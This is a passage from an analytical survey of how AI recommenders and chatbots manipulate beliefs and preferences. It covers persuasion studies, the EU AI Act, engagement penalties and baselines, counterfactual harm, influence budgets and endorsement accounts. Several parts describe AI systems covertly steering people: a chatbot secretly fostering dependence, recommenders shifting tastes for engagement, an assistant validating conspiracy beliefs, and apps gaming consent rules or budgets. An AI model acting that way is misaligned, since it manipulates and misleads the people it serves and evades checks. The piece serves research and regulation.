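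The outcomes differed much less. In the public policy studies, among people who started out on the opposite side, about 31% switched after reading the cards. About 46% switched after talking to the model under non-explicit steering and 49% under explicit steering. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means the same odds as in the control group and 2 means double the odds:

| Topic | Switched sides, explicit steering | Switched sides, non-explicit steering | Committed money, explicit steering | Committed money, non-explicit steering |
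|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 | 1.83 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Finance | 3.44 | 3.05 | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| Health | 1.42 | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

In policy and finance, conversations with the model clearly changed more minds than cards did. Most comparisons between the two kinds of steering showed no significant difference, but explicit steering made more people switch sides in health and strengthened more people's existing views in finance. For money, only the finance results differed clearly from the control group.

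People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on sources of information. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for multiple comparisons, so they don't show which tactics work.

The study's outcome measure also counts people whom the model persuaded with good arguments. Since the control group read one-sided cards, the odds ratios compare one kind of one-sided influence with another. In the process measure, the model that looked for tactics was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones, and human raters often disagreed too.

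*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), a smaller study, found a similar gap between process and outcome. In the study, 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and in some conversations the chatbot secretly pursued another goal, such as making the person more dependent on it. The researchers then applied nine scores from existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. Eight had almost no correlation with how much people's beliefs changed (between −0.05 and 0.04), and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. Language models that predicted the change directly from the conversation reached 0.38 to 0.46, which shows that the conversations contained information about the outcome that the nine scores mostly didn't capture.

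These results suggest that a company can't show that its system leaves beliefs alone by counting manipulative phrases, and that a regulator can't infer manipulation from a change in belief. The disclosure test connects the two measures because it tests how much of an outcome depends on a hidden process. Google DeepMind's design could include this test by adding a fourth group that is told the model's goal before the conversation.

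The process is harder to measure in recommenders, because they mostly select other people's words. A search for guilt trips and false urgency might find none in the news app's articles, even if the app's selection of them was making every reader partisan.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines several of these criteria. Article 5(1)(a), quoted in part in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, bans the marketing or use of AI that relies on "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only to techniques that have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of individuals or groups. They must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause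 or be likely to cause significant harm.

| Element of the rule | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Techniques beyond a person's consciousness | Covertness |
| "Purposefully" manipulative techniques | Intent |
| An objective *or* an effect of distorting behaviour | Intent or outcome |
| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | Interference with reason |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | Comparison with a baseline |
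| Significant harm | Harm |

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The European Commission issued non-binding guidelines on it two days later. *AI Act in practice*, from heise online, reported that the Commission had approved the guidelines but would formally adopt them only after translating them into all the EU's official languages. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* are dated 29 July 2025 and connect the ban with the EU's rules for audiovisual media, which already forbid subliminal techniques in advertising.

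The rule doesn't mention a system's incentives or whether people endorse how they have changed. Franklin and colleagues, analysing a June 2023 draft, propose reading the phrase "purposefully manipulative" in line with the definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. This reading would bring in the system's incentives.

Whether the rule covers the news app depends largely on how courts interpret the rule. Readers can see every article, so nothing is subliminal in the traditional sense of a stimulus too brief or faint to notice. Under the broad definition that Franklin and colleagues favour, the technique could count as subliminal because readers don't know how the selection affects them. A regulator would still have to show significant harm, which is hard to do for one reader whose tastes have become more partisan. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals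 may add up to a large harm to society. The music app seems to fall outside the rule under either definition because its listener isn't harmed.

Franklin and colleagues also object that the draft protected people's behaviour but not their preferences, and the final text still refers to behaviour. A system could change what people want now but not affect what they do until much later. The news reader's clicks change the next day, but the decision that matters most may be a vote several years later. By then it would be very hard to establish how that person would have voted without the app.

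## Manipulation as departure from how preferences would have evolved

People's preferences change even without a recommender. A reader may become partisan after an election or a new friendship, so a change in preferences alone doesn't show that a news app manipulated them. On one view, a recommender manipulates its users to the extent that it makes their preferences differ from what they would have been without it.

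Nobody can observe how a user's preferences would otherwise have evolved, so someone has to estimate it and then measure how far the user's actual preferences depart from that estimate. In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose a way to do both and argue that companies should do so before releasing a new recommender.

### Predicting preferences under a new policy

A company's logs show which lists of items it offered (researchers call each list a slate) and which item each user chose. They don't show preferences. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to infer them:

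1. The network reads a user's past slates and choices and estimates how likely each possible set of current preferences is.
2. A choice model, which is a formula for how people with given preferences pick from a slate, turns this estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice.
3. Training compares the prediction with the real choice and adjusts the network.

The designer has to supply the choice model. Carroll and colleagues use one in which the chance of picking an item rises exponentially with how well it fits the user's preferences. They argue that without such an assumption, it would be too hard to learn from clicks alone both what people want and how they act on it. Even with the assumption, different preferences can sometimes produce the same choices, although this caused little trouble in their experiments.

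The trained network can then simulate how users would respond to a policy that has never been used. At each step, the new policy offers a slate, the network predicts the user's preferences and samples a choice, and the simulation adds this step to the user's history. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of how preferences would develop. The network has to extrapolate to histories outside its training data, so the forecast should be better if the logs come from a variety of past policies.

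Existing users are harder to model because the old recommender has already influenced them. A forecast that starts today would take a reader's partisan taste as given, even if the recommender produced it. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices, and a third to estimate how those preferences would have evolved under a different policy. These counterfactual estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts.

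### Safe shifts and the random recommender

Carroll and colleagues list a few changes in preference, called "safe shifts," that they trust not to be very harmful. They flag any policy whose effects differ a lot from these shifts, without trying to say which changes are good. No list of safe shifts will be complete, so the method will also flag some harmless policies.

The crudest safe shift is for users to keep their initial preferences, but people's preferences routinely change, and a system that tried to prevent this would also be objectionable. The other candidate is the "natural preference shift," ideally the change people would undergo if they had access to all content, could take it all in, and had full control over how their preferences developed. No company can collect data on such people, so Carroll and colleagues substitute users who receive random recommendations. A random recommender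 still exposes people to content, but it can't select that content for its effect on them.

### The distance formula and the penalised objective

In this model, preferences and items are both lists of numbers. Engagement with an item is the product x·u, which is high when the item x fits the preferences u. The distance between a policy's effect and a safe shift is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·nₜ]

where xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is the user's actual preferences by then, and nₜ is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. The items are the same in both terms. D is therefore the engagement that the policy owes to the difference between the two sets of preferences.

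To train a recommender, Carroll and colleagues subtract two of these distances from engagement, one measured from initial preferences and one from natural preferences. If the penalties have weights ν₁ and ν₂, the objective works out as

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × actual engagement + ν₁ × engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement under natural preferences

The experiments give all three terms equal weight, so ν₁ and ν₂ are both one third. The recommender then does best with items that suit the preferences the user has now, the ones they had before, and the ones they would otherwise have developed. Unlike a path-specific objective, this one still counts the engagement gained by changing users' preferences. A recommender trained on it will therefore change those preferences if the gain outweighs the penalties.

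### The simulation

Real users' preferences can't be observed directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The simulation represents each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. Engagement with an item ranges from 1, when the directions match, to −1, when they are opposite. Users drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, judging by what it has just shown them. They also choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80° or, especially, 270°. A recommender can get more engagement from predictable users, so optimizing for engagement favours moving users' preferences towards these angles.

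All the users' preferences started near 130°. With random recommendations, they stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards one of the two regions. A policy trained with a long horizon drove them to a single spot in the other region. A myopic (one-step) policy did the same to a lesser degree.

The table gives total engagement for the items each policy led users to choose, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories. It scores the same items under the users' actual, initial and natural preferences:

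| Policy | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49. But the same items would have scored −1.09 with users whose preferences had developed naturally, so the policy's distance from natural preferences was 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58. The penalty reduced this distance to 0.71 and engagement to 5.28.

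The sums in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because the penalised policies were trained to maximise them. A rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked, but not that the sum is a good measure of what users want. Carroll and colleagues support that claim mainly by showing that the policies with low sums also produced the most worrying shifts.

In those tests the recommenders trained on the true simulated users, which a company couldn't do with real people. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the long-horizon tests with a learned user model. They generated 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, trained the model on 7,500 of them and checked its predictions on the rest. They trained recommenders on the learned model and scored them on the true users. The sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, so the method still worked without access to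 the users' real preferences during training.

The learned model was less reliable for auditing. It estimated the unpenalised policy's sum at 7.17, more than double the true figure. Under natural preferences, it gave that policy a score of 1.48, when the true score was −1.83. It still ranked the two policies correctly, but a company that relied on its estimates would have thought the worse policy much safer than it was.

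Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which long-horizon training would lead the recommender to change people's preferences, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. Real preferences also change as people's beliefs about the world change, and capturing this might take far more data. The model defines a preference as whatever explains a person's choice at that moment, so it may miss what the person wants in the long run.

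### How the baseline decides the verdict

The news example shows how much the choice of natural preferences matters. Clicks can serve as a measure of engagement. Suppose that without the app's policy, the reader would have had broad taste on k of the ten days and partisan taste on the rest.

Ten partisan items get 8.4 expected clicks. Under the reader's natural tastes they would get 0.3k + 0.9(10 − k), so the partisan policy's distance is 0.6(k − 1). Ten balanced items get 5.0 expected clicks. Under natural tastes they would get 0.5k + 0.2(10 − k), so the balanced policy's distance is 0.3(10 − k).

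If the baseline is a fixed front page of balanced items, the reader's preferences stay broad throughout and k is 10. The distance from natural preferences is then 8.4 − 3.0 = 5.4 for the partisan policy and 0 for the balanced policy, as most people would expect.

Now suppose the baseline is a random feed in which half the items are partisan. The reader is certain to be broad on day one, and the chance of still being broad halves each day after that, so the expected number of broad days is about two. The partisan policy's distance falls to 0.6, while the balanced policy's rises to 2.4. By this measure, the balanced policy interferes more, even though it leaves the reader's taste unchanged.

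The reversal depends on the change being permanent, because a single partisan item in the random feed is then enough to convert the reader for good. If a partisan item affected taste only on the following day, the random feed would leave the reader broad on 5.5 days on average, and the partisan policy would again be further from natural. The mix of items matters as well:

| Baseline | Broad days (k) | Distance of partisan policy | Distance of balanced policy |
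|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced front page | 10 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Random, half partisan, permanent change | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Random, half partisan, one-day change | 5.5 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| Random, one in ten partisan, permanent change | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

The two policies tie when k is 4. Publishers could therefore change the verdict on an app by producing more partisan articles, even if the app never showed any of them.

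The baseline also affects which policy a penalised recommender learns. With equal weights and the half-partisan random feed as the baseline, the partisan policy scores 8.4 + 3.0 + 7.8 = 19.2 and the balanced policy scores 5.0 + 5.0 + 2.6 = 12.6. With the front page as the baseline, the balanced policy scores slightly higher, at 15.0 to 14.4.

Another weakness of the formula is that D can be negative. Suppose the app shows one partisan item and then nine balanced ones. The reader turns partisan and gives only 0.3 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.1 clicks, whereas a reader who had stayed broad would have given 4.8. The distance from the front-page baseline is −2.7, which is lower than the balanced policy's 0, even though only this app changed its reader's taste. The measure thus gives a worse score to changes in taste that raise engagement and a better score to those that lower it. Carroll and colleagues say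 that other measures of distance could easily replace theirs.

The music app has the same numbers as the news app, so a baseline that treats the two users alike cannot distinguish the two apps. The ideal that the random recommender replaced would distinguish them. A listener with full control over their own tastes would start on jazz at once, so the all-jazz policy would be a distance of 0 from natural. The news reader would keep broad tastes, so the partisan policy would be 5.4 away. Random recommendations miss this difference because they don't depend on what each user wants to become.

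### Candidate baselines

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* lists four possible meanings of "the absence of a recommender": random recommendations, a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's recommender, and no platform at all.

Having no platform is closest to the ordinary meaning of "without the app." But the company's logs don't record what people do with their time after they leave. Field experiments that remove people's access to a platform can estimate its effect on a group, though not on a particular reader.

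A chronological feed is easier to produce. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, propose that regulators require each user's filtered feed to stay close to a baseline feed for that user, such as posts in time order from the accounts the user follows. Two feeds count as close if they would have similar effects on the user's decisions. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020), an earlier paper on this kind of audit, proves that if a platform passes, any user's decisions after seeing either feed are indistinguishable, at least in a mathematical limit.

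The audit needs no access to the platform's code or to private data, and it doesn't require anyone to rank opinions. Cen and colleagues see this as an advantage in the United States, where free-speech law makes it hard to regulate content directly. They admit that the audit's main limitation is that if a user enjoys conspiracy theories, the baseline feed will contain them, and so will a filtered feed that stays close to it. A chronological feed isn't free of the platform's influence either, since the platform may have suggested which accounts to follow.

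A rival's recommender is the least demanding baseline. If every news app makes its readers partisan, preferences on one app don't depart from those on the others, so no app counts as manipulative.

Researchers who study side effects in AI systems have met similar problems. They add a penalty for changing the world relative to some baseline, so that a robot doesn't break things on the way to its goal. If the baseline is the world's starting state, even the movement of a clock's hands is penalised, as *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) points out. This baseline also gives the system a reason to undo changes that people make, which *Low impact agency* (2023) calls the interference problem. A recommender penalised for any departure from initial preferences could likewise gain by reversing what a reader had learned from friends.

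Comparing the world with one in which the system never acted avoids that problem but can lead the system to undo its own useful work. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so saving it counts as a side effect, and the robot puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward to avoid the penalty. A tutoring program with this kind of penalty might teach a pupil something, collect its reward, and then try to make the pupil forget it.

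The usual remedy is to reset the baseline at every step to what would happen if the system did nothing from then on. This removes the system's reason to undo its earlier work, but it also ignores any damage already done. Once the news reader has become partisan, the baseline is a partisan reader, so later partisan items count as no change.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) identifies another fault, which is that a system incurs no penalty for side effects the baseline would also have caused. This is why the partisan policy does so well against random items.

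### When natural change is bad

Even a perfect estimate of natural change wouldn't show that the change was good. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* raises the question of what should happen if users would have become more polarised without the system. Suppose a reader's friends would have made them partisan by day three, but the app's balanced coverage prevents it. The reader would naturally have been broad on two days, so the balanced policy's distance is 2.4. The criterion therefore counts this beneficial effect as interference.

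*Constructive Alignment* makes the same point about addiction, discrimination and violence. A baseline of no intervention may be suitable for limiting manipulation, but it is a poor standard where people's existing preferences are part of the harm. Distance from a baseline measures how much a recommender has influenced someone, but judging whether that influence was bad also requires asking whether the person is worse off.

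### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the system had taken a default action:

harm = E[max(0, U_default − U_actual)]

U is the person's own utility, and the average is over what would have happened to that same person. The maximum keeps only the cases where the default would have been better, so gains to some people can't cancel losses to others.

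They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would also have died without it, so its harm is 0. Half of the people treatment 2 kills would have survived untreated, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

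A designer can multiply harm by a weight that reflects how much worse it is to cause a loss than to miss a gain, then subtract the result from utility. Richens and colleagues tried this with a published model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

They also prove that no objective based only on actions and outcomes can avoid needless harm in general. Under fairly mild conditions, the environment can always change so that the objective favours a more harmful action that brings no extra benefit, even if the system retrains afterwards. Avoiding this requires a causal model of what would have happened otherwise, which a log of clicks doesn't provide.

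Applied to the news app, this definition fixes part of the baseline problem. Suppose the reader values each day of broad taste at 1 and each day of partisan taste at 0. The partisan policy leaves the reader with nine fewer days of broad taste than a balanced front page would, so its harm against that baseline is 9. Against the half-partisan random feed, its harm is only about 1, because that feed would have kept the reader's taste broad for just two days. The balanced policy's harm is 0 against either baseline. The choice of baseline still changes the size of the harm, but it no longer makes the balanced app look worse than the partisan one.

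The definition also distinguishes the music app from the news app. If the listener values each day of liking jazz at 1, playing jazz does no harm and brings a benefit of 9 compared with a pop playlist. This distinction depends on the utilities, which someone has to find out or assume.

The default action still matters, as Richens and colleagues show with an example about golf clubs. Alice doesn't give Bob a set of clubs that he would have liked. If she is a friend who owes him nothing, the default is that he gets no clubs, and she has failed to benefit him. If she is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, the default is that he gets them, and she has harmed him. Similarly, whether a partisan feed harms its readers or only fails to inform them may depend on what the news app owes them. Richens and colleagues treat the default as an input and offer no general method for choosing it.

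*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes their utility to fall below that level. People may disagree about where the level should be, which Beckers and colleagues consider an advantage of the definition. For example, two people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may be disagreeing about the right default. In a dispute over a feed, the definition would help a company and its critics identify what they disagree about, but it would not resolve the disagreement.

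Another of Richens and colleagues' cases is relevant to the defence that a rival would have done the same. Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs moments before Eve would have robbed him. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so comparing the outcomes with and without Alice's robbery implies that she did him no harm. To avoid this result, Richens and colleagues hold fixed the fact that Eve didn't rob him and ask what would have happened if Alice hadn't either. Similarly, an examiner could hold fixed the fact that no rival app converted the reader. The reader would then have stayed broad, and the harm is again 9.

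Some systems have an obvious default. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that offers an expert a set of possible answers. The default is the expert working alone, so the software does harm only when the expert would have been right without it. The user chooses a limit on average harm, and the method looks for settings that stay below it. A recommender has no equally clear default, but designers can limit its influence in a similar way.

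### Influence budgets

The two caps in *Constructive Alignment* ration influence. Both apply to Δ(t), the gap at step t between people's average preferences under the recommender and under the baseline policy:

- **Cumulative influence:** the gaps, added up over all steps, must not exceed a budget B.
- **Single-step influence:** the gap at any one step must not exceed δ_max.

The first limit applies to the sum of the daily gaps, so a lasting change adds to the total every day. If broad taste is 0 and partisan taste is 1, the partisan policy has a gap of 1 from the front-page baseline on each of the last nine days, for a total of 9. The balanced policy has a total of 0.

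As written, the second limit caps the size of the gap, though the paper presents it as a cap on the speed of change. A policy could therefore open the largest permitted gap in a single step. Limiting speed would require capping how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

A budget can also postpone a change without preventing it. Suppose B is 2 and there is no single-step limit. The news app can show balanced items for seven days and partisan items for the last three. The reader is then partisan on days nine and ten, which uses exactly 2 units, and the app gets 7 × 0.5 + 0.3 + 2 × 0.9 = 5.6 expected clicks instead of 5.0. The reader stays partisan after day ten, but the budget does not count those days.

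Adding a single-step limit of 0.2 rules out this plan, but because the limits apply to averages, the app can still show partisan items to a randomly chosen fifth of its readers and balanced items to everyone else. The average gap is then 0.2 on each of nine days, for a total of 1.8, so the app stays within both limits and gets 0.2 × 8.4 + 0.8 × 5.0 = 5.68 clicks per reader. Polarisation can also leave the average position unchanged, if a feed pushes left-wing readers to the left and right-wing readers equally far to the right. A designer can prevent both problems by applying the limits to each reader separately, which requires an estimate of each reader's preferences.

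*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who ration their own use of a platform to control how far their opinions drift. This protects only people who notice the drift, and the news reader may not.

Budgets have the baseline problem too. Measured against the half-partisan random feed, the partisan policy uses about 1 unit and the balanced policy about 8, so a budget of 2 would allow only the partisan policy. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the baseline open and suggests that it should depend on the context, so the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. If the music app's baseline were a teacher who plays the listener jazz every day, its all-jazz policy would use none of its budget. But a designer would have to know that the listener wanted such a teacher before choosing that baseline.

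## Legitimacy as the user's own endorsement of the change

On another view, a change in someone's preferences is legitimate if the person endorses it. This view distinguishes the two apps without any baseline, because the listener wants to like jazz and the news reader has no wish to become partisan.

### Preferences about preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about what one's preferences should be or how they should change. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) mentions people who have sexist or racist instincts and want to be rid of them.

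Some meta-preferences concern what a person wants to prefer in the future. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* gives the example of one of its two authors, who dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A guilty pleasure is different, because a listener can be embarrassed about liking pop without wanting to lose that taste or asking for jazz.

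Ashton and Franklin argue that nobody can solve preference manipulation without knowing users' meta-preferences. They object that frozen preference models, penalties for unnatural shifts and path-specific objectives all leave out what the user wants to become. The two example apps support their argument, since they differ only in what their users want.

A defender of path-specific objectives could reply that a recommender that never exploits its influence on taste isn't manipulating anyone, whatever its users want. Ashton and Franklin answer that keeping people from the tastes they want is also bad, because it can trap them in preferences they would like to leave behind. Without this second claim, ignorance of meta-preferences would make recommenders less useful but not manipulative.

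### Permissible change and manipulation

Franklin, Ashton and their co-authors distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. Preferences change all the time, through habit, learning and other people's example. A change is permissible only if it fits the person's meta-preferences and comes about in a way the person accepts. Franklin et al. call preferences about the method "preference-change preferences". A listener might want to like jazz and still object to an app that used subliminal means to make them like it.

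Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as a deliberate change made by an outside party without the person's permission, whether or not the person notices. By this description, the news app that plans ahead manipulates its reader. The myopic app that turns a reader partisan by accident causes an unwelcome change without manipulating anyone. The music app is harder to classify, because nobody asked the listener's permission for the change and it is only by luck that the listener wants it.

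Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a listener who vaguely wishes to appreciate jazz but hates listening to it may be better off with pop.

### Ammann's account of legitimate value change

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann judges a value change by how it came about, not by whether the new values are good. In one example, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and comes to love the music. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only after joining a cult that reveres it and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Both end up with the same taste, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in the process.

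Ammann suggests that a change is legitimate to the extent that the person determines it and can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then took away her control.

A third character, Finley, has no view about jazz until a recommender starts showing Finley a stream of jazz videos. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Finley never set out to change, the company's commercial interests shaped the selection, and such feeds can encourage compulsive use, but none of this comes close to what the cult did. Many real users are probably like Finley, since few people have a view about every taste a feed might give them.

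The requirement that people can stop partway is hard for the two apps to meet. In both examples a single item changes the user for good, so the user can refuse only before the first day. Real tastes mostly change more slowly, so people have more chances to stop, provided they notice the change and have some control over the feed.

Ammann also thinks it can be wrong to block a legitimate change. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), she asks AI developers to avoid both this and causing illegitimate change. A society that kept people from pursuits that might change them would deny them a say in their own lives. Drawing on John Stuart Mill, she also argues that people need room to change their minds because they have often been mistaken about what is valuable.

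This can happen without anyone forbidding anything. Ammann borrows the idea of "value collapse" from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in which people adopt a simple measure of something they value and stop noticing what it leaves out, as when students concentrate on grades and lose sight of curiosity. Her example for AI is George, who asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant relies only on George's existing values, he is less likely to discover anything truly new to him.

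A music app that plays pop for ten days because the listener currently prefers it has the same fault. The loss is a matter of convenience if the listener can search for jazz, but it is much greater if they hear about new music only through the app.

### Asking before and asking afterwards

Endorsement can come before a change or after it, and the two examples show why the timing matters:

| Question | News reader | Music listener |
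|---|---|---|
| Before: do you want your taste to change in this way? | No | Yes |
| After: do you like what the app shows you? | Yes | Yes |
| After: are you glad the app changed your taste? | Perhaps | Yes |

The answers users gave beforehand distinguish the two apps. The second question doesn't, because both users now click on 90% of what they see. The third might, if the reader enjoys partisan articles but regrets enjoying them. But someone who has become partisan may have come to think that balanced news is for people who can't make up their minds, and will then be glad of the change.

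Conversations with AI assistants provide some evidence about whether users later endorse a change. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and a separate set that users had rated. In one group of about 50 cases, users adopted conspiracy theories and other distorted beliefs that the assistant had validated. Most still held these beliefs when the conversation ended, and conversations of this type got more approval than average. In another group of about 50, users sent personal messages that the assistant had drafted and often regretted it immediately. Conversations of that type got much less approval than average.

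So the later answer revealed actions people regretted but not beliefs they had adopted. But the researchers could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation. They also identified the second type partly by signs of regret, so its low ratings are unsurprising.

### Pettigrew's changing selves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein rely on people's later judgment in their test for "nudges", which steer people by changing how a choice is presented. A nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes this to mean that the person would be glad of the nudge afterwards if they had all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no irrational biases. The test concerns the nudge itself, which matters because people can be glad of a choice and still resent having been steered into it.

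Pettigrew worries mainly about nudges that change what people value. Suppose a government nudges someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting. The new parent bonds with the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test, even though it served an end the person didn't have at the time. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy either way. The news reader might likewise be content whether they stay broad or become partisan.

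An obvious repair is to require a yes both before and after. The news app fails this test and the music app passes it. Pettigrew gives a case where even two yeses aren't enough:

| When the person is asked | Value of a child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

This person always prefers parenthood to a child-free life, but adopting a child would make them value both far less. They seem better off staying child-free and living with a slight regret.

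Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves and to take a weighted average of the values they assign to each possible life. If the present self counts three times as much as the future one, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and not adopting scores 120. A nudge is legitimate if such averages favour it both before and after the nudge.

This has the awkward result that the news app's feed would fail if it made readers mildly partisan but could pass if it made them fanatical. Suppose a reader now values a broad-minded life at 10 and a partisan one at 2, and would keep those values if left alone. With the same weights, the average before the change is higher for the partisan life if the converted reader would value it at more than 34 (¾ × 2 + ¼ × 34 = 10). The average after the change would then be higher for the partisan life too.

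Pettigrew's partial answer is that people do not have to give any weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. But a reader may find partisanship unattractive without finding it abhorrent. The weights are also hard to discover, and many people have never set any.

For people who haven't, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that they would have set their weights in its favour. Otherwise, a powerful actor would be shaping people's ends in ways they wouldn't have chosen. He is writing about governments but suggests that the worry may extend to any actor with great power over someone's life, which could well include a large platform. This would count against converting users like Finley merely because they had no view.

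### The regress objection

Ashton and Franklin admit that if the user's wishes decide what is legitimate, a recommender can try to change those wishes first. For example, a news app that needed the user's consent before showing partisan items could show articles praising people who take sides for a few days, and then ask.

The incentive is strong. Even if nobody clicked on anything for the first three days, seven days of partisan items would bring in 0.3 + 6 × 0.9 = 5.7 expected clicks, compared with 5.0 for ten days of balanced ones. A consent rule removes the reward for converting people without asking them, but it creates a reward for influencing their answer.

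Requiring users to endorse the change in their meta-preferences as well leads to an infinite regress, because that endorsement relies on a further preference, which the app might also have shaped. Pettigrew makes the general point that people choose some of their ends on the basis of other ends, which at some stage come from family, friends, society and the media, so nobody's wishes are entirely their own.

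The philosopher Gerald Dworkin replies that autonomy doesn't require this. It is enough that people endorse their ends when they reflect on them and on how they were formed. But as Pettigrew observes, the nudged parent endorses the new ends on reflection, so this reply has the same problem as asking people afterwards whether they endorse the change.

A more modest reply works better for recommenders. To judge one app, an examiner needs only wishes that *this app* hasn't shaped, even if other things have. A new user's answer at sign-up meets that condition. Ashton and Franklin also expect meta-preferences to be fairly stable, since walking past a fast-food restaurant changes what people want for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. But serious illness can change even that wish, and an answer from years ago may no longer reflect what the person wants.

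### What people can't foresee

People may also agree to a change without knowing what it will be like, though they predict their reactions quite well while their tastes stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, studied members of the film site MovieLens who guessed how they would rate films they hadn't seen. For the 551 guesses that members followed with a rating at least a day later, the correlation between guess and rating was 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's own recommender and 0.54 to 0.59 for models that the researchers trained.

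Chen and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell in which people mispredicted how their liking would change with repeated exposure. This matters for real listeners because their tastes may shift gradually as they hear more jazz, whereas the listener in the example changes after one song. But people may not need full foresight. Daniel, in Ammann's account, had only an inkling of what jazz had to offer, and that seems reason enough to try it as long as he could stop.

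Asking for the user's endorsement can also fail when change is gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love can transform people little by little, though no single coffee or dinner does. Suppose a reader would accept a move of one point on a ten-point scale of partisanship but would refuse a move of ten. If the app asks before each one-point move, and the reader judges each from their current position, agreeing ten times takes them to a position they would have refused at the start. The app therefore has to ask about the final position as well as the next step.

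### Harmful changes that users want

Some people want to become more extreme, and a feed could help them. On this view, the feed's influence would not be manipulation if they endorsed the change, but their endorsement would not make the result good for them or for anyone else. A company can still refuse to help them, just as a teacher can turn down a willing pupil.

A wish that itself comes from mistreatment is more troubling. *Constructive Alignment* draws on feminist and critical race scholarship that traces some people's preferences about work, care and obedience to unequal power. A woman who grew up being told to defer to others may sincerely want a feed that makes her more deferential. Her endorsement doesn't settle whether the designer should override her, and so decide which preferences are best, or let the app deepen a harm that others began.

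### Why platforms might not ask

In the examples, asking users to approve the change can only lower the company's expected clicks. Converting everyone yields 8.4 expected clicks per user, while each user who refuses yields 5.0. If half refuse, the average falls to 6.7.

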